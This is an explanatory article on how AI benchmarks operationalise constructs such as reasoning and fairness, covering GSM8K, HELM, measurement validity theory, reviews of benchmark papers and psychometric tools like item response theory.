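# What AI Evaluations Aim to Measure and What They Measure in Practice

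## What evaluations are for and what they set out to measure

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence models and judging them by the results. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A language model, for example, takes in text and generates text. Developers evaluate models while building them, and researchers, auditors and policymakers do so to learn what a model can do and where it fails. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines a model evaluation as any system that takes a model as input and produces output used to judge it. That output may be a number, a table or prose.

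Many evaluations use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items (questions or tasks) with a metric, which is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. People usually care less about the items themselves than about a property such as reasoning ability or fairness, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from measurements. Such a property is called a construct. Operationalising a construct means choosing a task, a set of items and a metric to measure it.

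### GSM8K as an example

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to diagnose why language models failed at "multi-step mathematical reasoning". They represented this construct with 8,500 word problems written by people, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution has two steps, multiplying 4 by 24 to get 96 and dividing 96 by 16 to get 6. Every problem takes two to eight such steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them.

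The metric is exact match. If item i has the reference answer yᵢ and the model gives ŷᵢ, the score over n items is

score = (1/n) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 when the two numbers are the same and 0 otherwise. Since language models tend to write out their working, software first has to find the answer in the text. The researchers behind *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) took the last number in the output, whatever preceded it. Those behind *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applied both a strict and a flexible extraction rule.

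Much of the construct goes unmeasured. Exact match does not assess the reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number by a flawed route. The metric can also mark a correct answer wrong when the reference answer is mistaken. In another of their sample items, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. That comes to 22, which leaves 14, but the reference solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11.

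The score also depends on the set-up, which is everything around the model during a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, so their scores are for models with a calculator. When they trained a model of six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give the final answer with no intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%, although the items and the metric stayed the same.

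GSM8K was hard for only a few years. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models on it for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The best scored 52.1%, the next 35.0%, and no other scored above 16%. By early 2025 the leading models scored about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting results on it. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish them.

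Models' failure to score the last few per cent was usually attributed to errors in the questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on a random sample of 300 questions. They discarded 26 as badly written, including one that began with ten cattle stalls and later mentioned twenty, and corrected the answer to one more. That makes 9%, although their introduction gives the rate as 5%. Both figures are well above the 1.7% that Cobbe and colleagues had estimated from disagreements among their contractors, and the true rate may be higher, because the team inspected only questions that at least one model had got wrong. But the explanation was only partly right. Leading models still failed some elementary word problems after the clean-up, so a score of 95% had hidden faults in both the questions and the models.

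Researchers also disagree about whether a high score reflects reasoning at all. The GSM-Symbolic paper, published in 2025, reported that performance collapsed when researchers altered the problems, such as by adding irrelevant details, and took this as a sign of pattern matching. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 repeat of the experiment with three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The large drops recurred, but they shrank drastically when the experimenters removed problems in which the added detail might reasonably have affected the answer. At least for those models, much of the apparent failure of reasoning seems to have come from ambiguous questions.

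### Three purposes and five constructs

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) is a survey of general-purpose AI models by a large group at Stanford University. In its section on evaluation, Rishi Bommasani, Kawin Ethayarajh and Omar Khattab wrote that, in theory, evaluation measures constructs such as accuracy, robustness, fairness, efficiency and environmental impact to support progress, understanding and documentation. In practice, its usefulness depends on how people design and carry out evaluations.

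Researchers use evaluations to track progress, comparing models to see whether a new one improves on the old. Evaluations also help them understand which behaviours a model exhibits and how it performs on different subsets of data. A third use is documentation, which summarises a model's behaviour for the people who make decisions about it.

A benchmark can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Faulty items in GSM8K don't change how two models rank if they lower both scores equally. But someone deciding whether to trust a model with invoices needs to know whether it makes a mistake once in twenty problems or once in a thousand, and the faulty items must be removed to measure that.

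Accuracy is how correct a model's outputs are. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from those in training or testing. Fairness concerns whether a model treats people and social groups justly. Efficiency relates what a model achieves to the time, computation, data or money it uses. Environmental impact is the burden that building and running the model places on the environment, for example through energy use and emissions.

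These five things differ in kind. Fairness is one of what Liang and colleagues call "complex and contested social constructs", and different people will define and measure it differently. Environmental impact depends on hardware and power supply as much as on the model. Measured accuracy depends on which test items somebody chose. This is easy to forget because the word "accuracy" also names a metric, the share of items answered correctly, which is partly why accuracy looks the most straightforward of the five. The question of validity, meaning how far the evidence supports a given reading of a score, arises for accuracy as much as for fairness.

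The 2021 paper also criticized the field's standard format for presenting results, the leaderboard, which ranks systems publicly by a single criterion, usually some form of accuracy. It acknowledged that leaderboards had brought rapid gains but questioned whether those gains were general, and it called for measuring all five constructs. Because people weigh these properties differently, it argued that users should be able to adjust a ranking to their own priorities.

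### The general model and the adapted model

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Adaptation may mean fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, or prompting, which is putting instructions or examples into the input. Bommasani and colleagues therefore distinguish intrinsic evaluation of the foundation model itself from extrinsic evaluation of the model after it has been adapted to a task. Extrinsic results also depend on the method of adaptation.

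GSM8K illustrates how easily the two run together. Cobbe and colleagues adapted versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in two ways. One was plain fine-tuning. In the other, a fine-tuned model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the most promising. With a verifier, the version with six billion parameters slightly outscored the plainly fine-tuned version with 175 billion. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that the smaller foundation model was better at mathematics, when the whole advantage came from the adaptation. (Unequal resources spent on adaptation cause the same trouble on a larger scale.)

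A language model that serves as a foundation model can itself be evaluated with little effort by measuring how well it predicts the next word in unseen text, the task it was trained on. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. It can't compare models with different training objectives, and skill at prediction is informative only if it correlates with the qualities people care about. A year later, Liang and colleagues found some support for the second concern. Across families of models, prediction on a large text collection called The Pile was a poor guide to accuracy on tasks, though the comparison is less clear because only some of the models had trained on The Pile.

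Evaluators had two other options. They could adapt a model to many tasks and infer its general quality from the combined results, although each result would reflect the adaptation as well as the model. Or they could test directly for a particular capability or bias. The case for direct testing rested on GPT-3, whose developers discovered by working with the model that it could pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Nobody had trained it to do this, and scores on standard tasks would not have revealed the ability. The 2021 paper acknowledged that direct testing had no settled method. It suggested borrowing from psychology and checking whether a direct measure predicts results on actual tasks.

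### What researchers reported between 2017 and 2021

The 2021 section also claimed that evaluation had historically meant reporting performance, usually accuracy, on a held-out test set. To test this, Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers from leading conferences, half in natural language processing and half in computer vision. The language papers came from the ACL meetings of 2017 to 2021, with 20 from each year. The vision papers came from CVPR in 2019, 2020 and 2021 and from MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, in 2021, with 25 from each meeting. The researchers divided the papers among themselves by expertise and settled on a set of labels through repeated rounds of coding and discussion. For each paper, they recorded which metrics it reported, whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and what analysis accompanied the scores.

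Five papers contained no evaluation of a model. The counts for the other 195 overlap because a paper could use several kinds of data and analysis.

| Papers reporting | ACL (97) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data from the training distribution | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Test data from elsewhere | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
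| Error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Nine in ten papers tested on the same kind of data the model had trained on, and about one in eight indicated how much its scores might vary. None contained a fairness analysis, although fairness in machine learning was already a well-known concern. Few discussed trade-offs such as accuracy against resource use. The sample supports the 2021 claim for the research literature of its time, but it is small and predates general-purpose chatbots. It also comes from academic conferences, so it cannot show what companies did before releasing a product.

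Hutchinson and colleagues argue that whether a model is good depends on what it is for, just as the right glass for a toddler differs from the right glass for serving wine to one's boss. A learner-centric evaluation judges a learning method by whether it generalises from its examples, so testing on data from the training distribution is a reasonable choice. An application-centric evaluation is meant to predict what will happen when a particular model is used in a particular setting, alongside people and other systems. Problems arise when someone treats a learner-centric result as a prediction of what will happen in an application.

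That reading takes six assumptions, which the paper sets out as a chain of approximations. Write M for the model, S for its surroundings, U for usefulness, X for the inputs, Y for the correct answers and Ŷ for the model's answers, with small letters for single cases and primes for the test data:

Understand(M + S) ≈ U(M + S) ≈ U(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ U(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E[U(ŷ, y)] ≈ P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

Suppose a school wants a homework helper and looks up a model's GSM8K score. Six simplifications separate that score, which is exact-match accuracy on a test set, from a full evaluation of the model as a homework helper. The first is to count only consequences, which leaves out how the developer obtained the training data. The second is to consider only questions and answers, which leaves out the teacher who might catch a mistake. The third is to ignore the questions once the model has answered them, so nobody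 learns whether its errors cluster in fractions or among pupils who write in a second language. The fourth is to turn each outcome into a number and average the numbers. The fifth is to treat all wrong answers as equally bad. The sixth is to assume that the benchmark's questions are like the pupils' own homework.

Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators cannot always avoid these assumptions, and ask them to state the ones they make. More elaborate tests usually avoid one or two of the assumptions but make the rest. For example, a test of robustness to new kinds of data does not rely on the sixth assumption but may still rely on the other five.

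### HELM and the effect of access

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published in 2022 by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, was an early attempt to measure many properties at once. They chose 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, domain and language, such as answering questions or summarising news in English. They applied seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Most of the rest had no clear meaning, such as the rate of toxic text in a task where the model writes no text. HELM included GSM8K in a separate group of tests for particular skills.

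HELM gave all 30 models, from 12 organisations, the same style of prompt. Before HELM, published results for the average model covered 17.9% of the core scenarios, often under conditions that ruled out comparison. HELM raised that figure to 96%.

To choose its metrics, the team compiled 32 desirable properties from the topics that AI conferences list in their calls for papers. It kept the seven that an outsider could measure on every model with only black-box access, meaning the ability to send in text and receive text and probabilities back. This rule excluded interpretability, which requires looking inside the model, privacy, which requires knowing how the model was made, and accountability, which depends on the social context in which people use the model.

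HELM selected constructs by whether evaluators had the access needed to measure them, without considering how much each one mattered. Of the five constructs in the 2021 statement, accuracy, robustness and fairness met this rule. Efficiency met it in part, because an outsider can time a model's answers but cannot observe its training. Environmental impact did not meet it. Liang and colleagues included environmental impact and training efficiency as partial exceptions, for models whose developers had disclosed some of the figures. The rule was reasonable because some of the 30 models were closed, and a comparison across all of them could use only the access that all of them allowed. The team also published a list of what was missing. But developers control access, so such a rule lets the companies under evaluation partly decide what is measured.

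According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers took over maintaining the project on 1 June 2026; its leaderboards will stay online, but the maintainers will add no new evaluations. HELM's grid therefore covers only earlier models.

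## How a construct becomes a score, and what makes the score valid

HELM's designers had to decide what "fairness" and "toxicity" would mean in a test before they could put numbers in their grid. Social scientists face the same task when they measure democracy or ideology, and they have spent decades building a theory of measurement for it. The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one version of that theory to AI. In that version, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001) distinguished four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

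### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues use throughout the example of a company that wants to know how often its chatbot produces text that demeans social groups. The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeans social groups". It includes every social group and every idea of what demeaning involves, even ideas that contradict each other.

The systematised concept is one explicit definition that connects the idea to things an observer could find in a text. The company might restrict itself to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then define demeaning text as text that dehumanises or offends these groups or threatens their sense of security or dignity. Nobody can count that yet, so the company goes on to list particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern gives an indicator,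 a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in one of the chatbot's outputs. If cₖ is the count for pattern k and there are K patterns, the amount of demeaning text in an output is

D = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K.

Adding the terms without weighting them is also a decision, because it treats a comparison with an animal as exactly as demeaning as a comparison with a disease.

The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce the counts. The company could train a classifier to find the patterns, or it could ask people to mark them. If it asks people, it must choose among sociolinguists, members of the three groups and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and write guidelines with examples and counterexamples. The measurements are the numbers the company gets by applying its instruments to a sample of outputs. Ordinary conversations and deliberate attempts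 to provoke the chatbot will give different numbers.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Their main examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. Both include a general definition of a stereotype, but neither has instructions for recognising one in a text, so the crowdworkers who helped build the benchmarks had to rely on their own understanding. One worker might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another might not, and the score mixes their views in unknown proportions.

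A missing definition also makes it harder for people to challenge what an evaluation measures. Someone with a disability can read a list of patterns and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but few people could spot that omission by inspecting a classifier. Properties that seem technical need definitions too. To measure how often a model repeats its training data, evaluators must decide whether a match requires 30 or 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and whether a translation counts. Those choices change the measured rate, which can become evidence in a copyright dispute.

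### Repeatable and right

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; appeared at a conference in 2021) brought social scientists' tools for checking measurements to machine learning. It separates reliability ("can it be repeated?") from validity ("is it right?").

The GSM8K problem about Tina's sodas shows that a result can be repeatable but wrong. Its reference answer is mistaken, so exact-match scoring marks the correct answer wrong every time anyone runs the test.

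Jacobs and Wallach explain the reason with a person's height. Each measurement is ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is the error in measurement n. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. But people overstate their height on dating websites, men more than women, and averaging a million such reports still gives a figure that is too high. Repeating a measurement shows how much the errors scatter, but can't expose an error that always goes in the same direction. A score that scatters too much can't be valid either. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next.

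The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for traits that nobody can check directly. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs and to observations, which they called a nomological network. Validating a test, in their view, meant checking whether its scores showed those relations (Freiesleben 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). Samuel Messick later moved the emphasis to whether evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, and he counted the consequences of that use as part of the score's validity. Jacobs and Wallach, drawing on both traditions, treat validity as a matter of degree, to be established with several kinds of evidence.

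The examples below that involve demeaning text and mathematics come from Wallach and colleagues, and those about tax forms and number sequences from Freiesleben.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test covers the important parts of the construct | A count of demeaning text that ignores common slurs is incomplete |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with the real-world outcome they stand in for | If someone picks a model for tax forms by its reasoning score, models with higher scores should fill in the forms better |
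| Predictive | Whether scores predict other things that go with the construct | Counts of demeaning text should be higher when the prompt mentions the groups in question |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other sound measures of the same construct | Two benchmarks of continuing number sequences should give similar results |
| Discriminant | Whether scores are free of things the test should not measure | Some mathematics scores vary with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data |
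| Ecological | Whether scores match behaviour in realistic settings | A model that rejects sexist statements in a questionnaire should also write fair reference letters |
| Consequential | What happens to people when others use the score | A filter that relies on counts of demeaning text may block advice to members of those groups on writing about their own lives |

Authors draw these distinctions differently, and some treat predictive validity as a form of criterion validity. A test can pass some of these checks and fail others. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as a group of 150 people did, and changing the punctuation at the end of the prompt made little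 difference. Reversing the order of the answer options made a large difference, and one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. The team called the overall reliability moderate.

The scores also correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with behaviour by having the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black people who were moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of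 stereotyped language that can count against women in hiring.

One possible explanation is that blunt statements about women set off safeguards that a request for a letter does not. The study used only one realistic task per construct and 16 models, so the exact correlations are uncertain. It still shows why agreement between tests is weak evidence when the tests could share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Scores that all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will probably agree, even if arrests are a poor stand-in.

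### From a score to a claim

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, proposed treating validity as an argument whose steps anyone can inspect. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply his approach to machine learning and write it as M ∧ A → I: a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. To go from a model's score to the claim that its ability will be useful somewhere, a person needs to assume that:

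1. the evaluators scored the items correctly;
2. the items represent the task;
3. the task represents the construct;
4. the construct carries over from the test to the use.

Scoring fails when the answer key is wrong, when software extracts the wrong part of an answer, or when the metric rewards something other than a correct answer. ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, gives each photograph one label, although about 20% of them have several plausible labels. To compensate, its organisers count a model as correct if any of its five guesses matches the label. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a model shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for guessing the right breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer and things likely to be seen near a dog in the street gets none.

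Test items represent the task if they are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, if they are drawn at random from the population of cases that interests the evaluator, and if there are enough of them for the average score to settle near its expected value. Biased selection is easy to overlook. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result doesn't show how well a language model handles large, awkward ones. Even careful sampling can produce a test set that differs from the one intended. When a team rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, which the team attributed to subtle differences in how it had collected them.

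A task can misrepresent a construct by leaving part of it out, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or by letting something else affect the score, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. GSM8K illustrates the first problem. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but more doubtful as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The second problem can arise in about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed, where a correct answer can lose the mark because it must be in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for exchanging data between programs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 guide to such trials, warns that irrelevant influences can also raise scores, as when AI makes people's work fluent or wordy without improving their skill.

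Finally, an ability that shows up in a test may not show up in use, because the model has changed, the requests are different, or the surrounding software and people affect the result. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

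A weak premise narrows a claim but doesn't always invalidate it. ImageNet scores fall sharply when models are tested on different photographs, yet the ranking of the models stays much the same across many image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which of two models classifies images better. The scores are a poor guide to how often either model will misclassify photographs from other collections.

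### Whether the steps can be chained

Support for the four premises usually comes from separate studies by different people. It is tempting to think that if each study is sound, so is the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this does not follow. The question for Reynolds is projectibility, meaning whether evidence from observed cases warrants a particular claim about unobserved ones. In symbols,

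Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where Warr(C) means that the evidence warrants step C, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means taking step C₁ and then step C₂.

Sometimes the studies leave an important failure unmeasured. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical cases, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that looks up texts for itself. Neither study measures how often the memos overlook the decisive court ruling. If the product misses that ruling on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't run their own search, a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though both findings are true.

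Studies can also match in every respect and still fail to combine. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft is defective, and Z whether the memo is still defective after a lawyer's review. The probability that someone choosing a system wants to know is

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B).

A study of lawyers' reviews normally gives P(Z | D), which averages over all systems. Substituting it is safe if, once we know whether a draft is defective, the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether the review will succeed.

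Even an accurate average catch rate can wrongly predict which system will leave more defective memos after review. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts and the other produces 40. Lawyers catch 45 of these 50, or 90%. If that rate held for each system, 1 defective memo would survive from the high-scoring system and 4 from the other. But suppose the high-scoring system's defects are mostly omitted rulings, which are hard to notice, while the other's are mostly invented citations, which are easy to check. If the lawyers catch 6 of the 10 and 39 of the 40, then 4 defective memos survive from the high-scoring system and 1 from the other.

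Reynolds proposes recording the same five things for every study: which system it tested, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. Where one study's conclusion doesn't match the next one's starting point, someone has to supply the missing evidence. Even where everything matches, evaluators still have to look for differences that an average has hidden. They can also bypass the chain by testing the finished system on real requests where people will use it. That would justify using the system there, but it wouldn't show whether the benchmark measures legal reasoning. Reynolds concedes that Kane's approach already allows for all this. The worked cases are also hypothetical, so they show that a chain of sound studies can break, but not how often.

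### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues examined how far benchmark creators support these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that did not test the capabilities of language models, did not introduce a benchmark with results, or needed audio or video, leaving 522. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, its F1 score, which penalises both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, was 84%. A team of 29 expert reviewers checked the 522 papers by hand, also removing benchmarks that merely repackaged old ones, and kept 445.

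One reviewer read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its metrics and its authors' claims. To check consistency, the team had a random 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is

κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q),

where p is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and q is the number of possible answers. Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would correspond to agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore less exact than their decimals suggest.

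| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some items by convenience | 39.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scored only by exact match | 40.7% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of validity | 53.4% |

Most authors defined their subject, but 47.8% of the definitions were for concepts with many competing definitions or no clear one, such as "harmlessness". A general definition, which StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also had, is only the start of a systematised concept. The definitions therefore only partly answer Wallach and colleagues' complaint.

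Convenience sampling means using whatever data is readily available. It was the only sampling method in 12.3% of the papers and was combined with other methods in another 27.0%, which weakens the assumption that the items represent the task. Few papers used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working query for a real database structure, which makes it harder to infer performance in real use from test scores. The frequent use of exact-match scoring is less worrying in itself. It suits arithmetic but not reference letters, so it is a problem only where an open-ended ability has been reduced to questions with one right answer. Statistical tests were about as rare as in the older sample studied by Hutchinson and colleagues.

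The 53.4% for validity evidence is a generous count, because reviewers included authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with similar ones, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its automatic screening may have discarded some eligible papers. Bean and colleagues found some weakness in almost every paper they reviewed.

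### Whether a score needs a construct at all

One might object that a score only has to predict something useful. An employer doesn't need a theory of talent if a work sample predicts good performance, and a law firm doesn't need to know whether a model can "reason" if it has measured the defects in its own finished memos. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what to predict, describes a similar attitude among people who estimate poverty from satellite images. They often call the task "predicting poverty" instead of "measuring poverty", which directs attention to predictive performance and away from validity. Reynolds partly agrees, accepting that a score can predict a limited outcome without measuring any single underlying ability.

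But somebody has to choose the outcome, and the choice can be a poor one. American healthcare providers have used models to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. Many of these models predict the cost of a patient's future care and treat high costs as high needs. But costs also depend on access to care, so two equally ill patients can have very different costs. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with comparable costs did not have comparable health. A model could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients, and describing that failure requires a notion of need that is separate from cost.

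Hiring raises the same problem. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends checking predictions against later outcomes that matter for the job instead of relying on agreement with recruiters. A system that predicts recruiters' choices perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. Predictions can also fail because a correlation between score and outcome among last year's models may disappear among this year's. Evaluators who have no idea why the two were correlated can only keep testing. The objection succeeds when the outcome is what people care about and they have measured it where they will use the system, but it does not justify presenting a benchmark as a measure of reasoning.

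Accepting constructs doesn't require believing in a hidden quantity inside the model, though the psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks nobody can yet show this for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected relations, starting with relations that psychologists have established for people, but admits that abilities in language models may be related to each other differently.

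It also matters which way the construct and its indicators are connected. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, distinguish two kinds of measurement model. In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators. If ξ is reasoning ability and xᵢ is the score on puzzle type i, then

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ,

where λᵢ is how strongly ability affects that score and δᵢ is error. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct. If η is the construct and the yᵢ are its parts, then

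η = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + γₘyₘ,

where the weights γᵢ fix how much each part counts. The total for demeaning text is a formative measure whose weights all equal 1.

The two measurement models call for different checks. If one ability causes all the puzzle scores, AI models that do well on one type of puzzle should tend to do well on the others. This is why researchers look at correlations between benchmarks. An evaluator could also drop one type of puzzle and still measure the same ability. Neither point applies to a formative measure. If a chatbot often compares people to animals but never to diseases, that is no reason to doubt the total, and dropping a pattern from the measure changes what the total means.

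An average over tests of law, mathematics and coding could be an estimate of one underlying ability or a weighted index of separate results, and people who argue about benchmarks of general ability don't always specify which they mean. Treating it as an estimate requires evidence that the scores rise and fall together across models, while treating it as an index requires a justification for the weights, including equal ones.

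## Do benchmarks measure the things they are named after?

Researchers run many models on many benchmarks to see whether the scores rise and fall together. Benchmarks that measure the same construct should rank the models similarly, and should agree more with each other than with benchmarks that measure other constructs. Several teams made such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, using statistical tools that psychologists developed for testing people.

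### Separating the trait from the test format

Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests measure the same trait or merely because their questions are asked in the same way. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed distinguishing these cases by measuring each of several traits with each of several methods and arranging all the correlations in a table.

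In the invented example below, a team tests a group of models on reasoning and on refusal (how reliably they decline harmful requests). It tests each one twice, once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers graded by a language model, called a model judge. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one rises as the other falls.

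| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Refusal, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.25 | (0.90) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Refusal, written | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.90) |

The values in brackets are the tests' reliabilities. The two values of 0.70 are correlations between tests of the same trait in different formats, and they should be high. The other four correlations are between different traits and should be lower. The format has a small effect here, because different traits correlate at 0.25 when they share a format and at 0.10 when they don't. If the values of 0.70 and 0.25 were swapped, the tests would mostly be measuring how well models handle each format.

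Such a table uses only the total score on each test. Item response theory, another tool from psychology, works with the individual answers. In its one-parameter form, the probability that model m answers item i correctly is

P(Yₘᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ))).

Yₘᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, θₘ is the model's ability, and bᵢ is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and 12% on an item of difficulty 3. Nobody observes θ or b directly, which is why θ is called a latent (hidden) trait. Software estimates both by finding the values that best explain which models got which items right.

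This form assumes that all the answers depend on a single trait and that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. A two-parameter form relaxes the second assumption by multiplying θₘ − bᵢ by a discrimination parameter aᵢ, which is larger for items that separate models better.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both tools to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected 17 benchmarks of four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 benchmarks of seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, detection of unsafe content, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). Over-refusal means declining harmless requests that look harmful. Benchmark authors describe their subjects inconsistently, so the team assigned these labels itself, using HELM's categories where it could. It then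 ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items per benchmark.

The team dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. Four were saturated, meaning that the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than they had in HELM, largely because of formatting. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to answer in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items called for a two-step route, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. The comparison with HELM was coarse, with only three models, and covered only the 14 shared benchmarks, so it may have missed other unreliable rankings.

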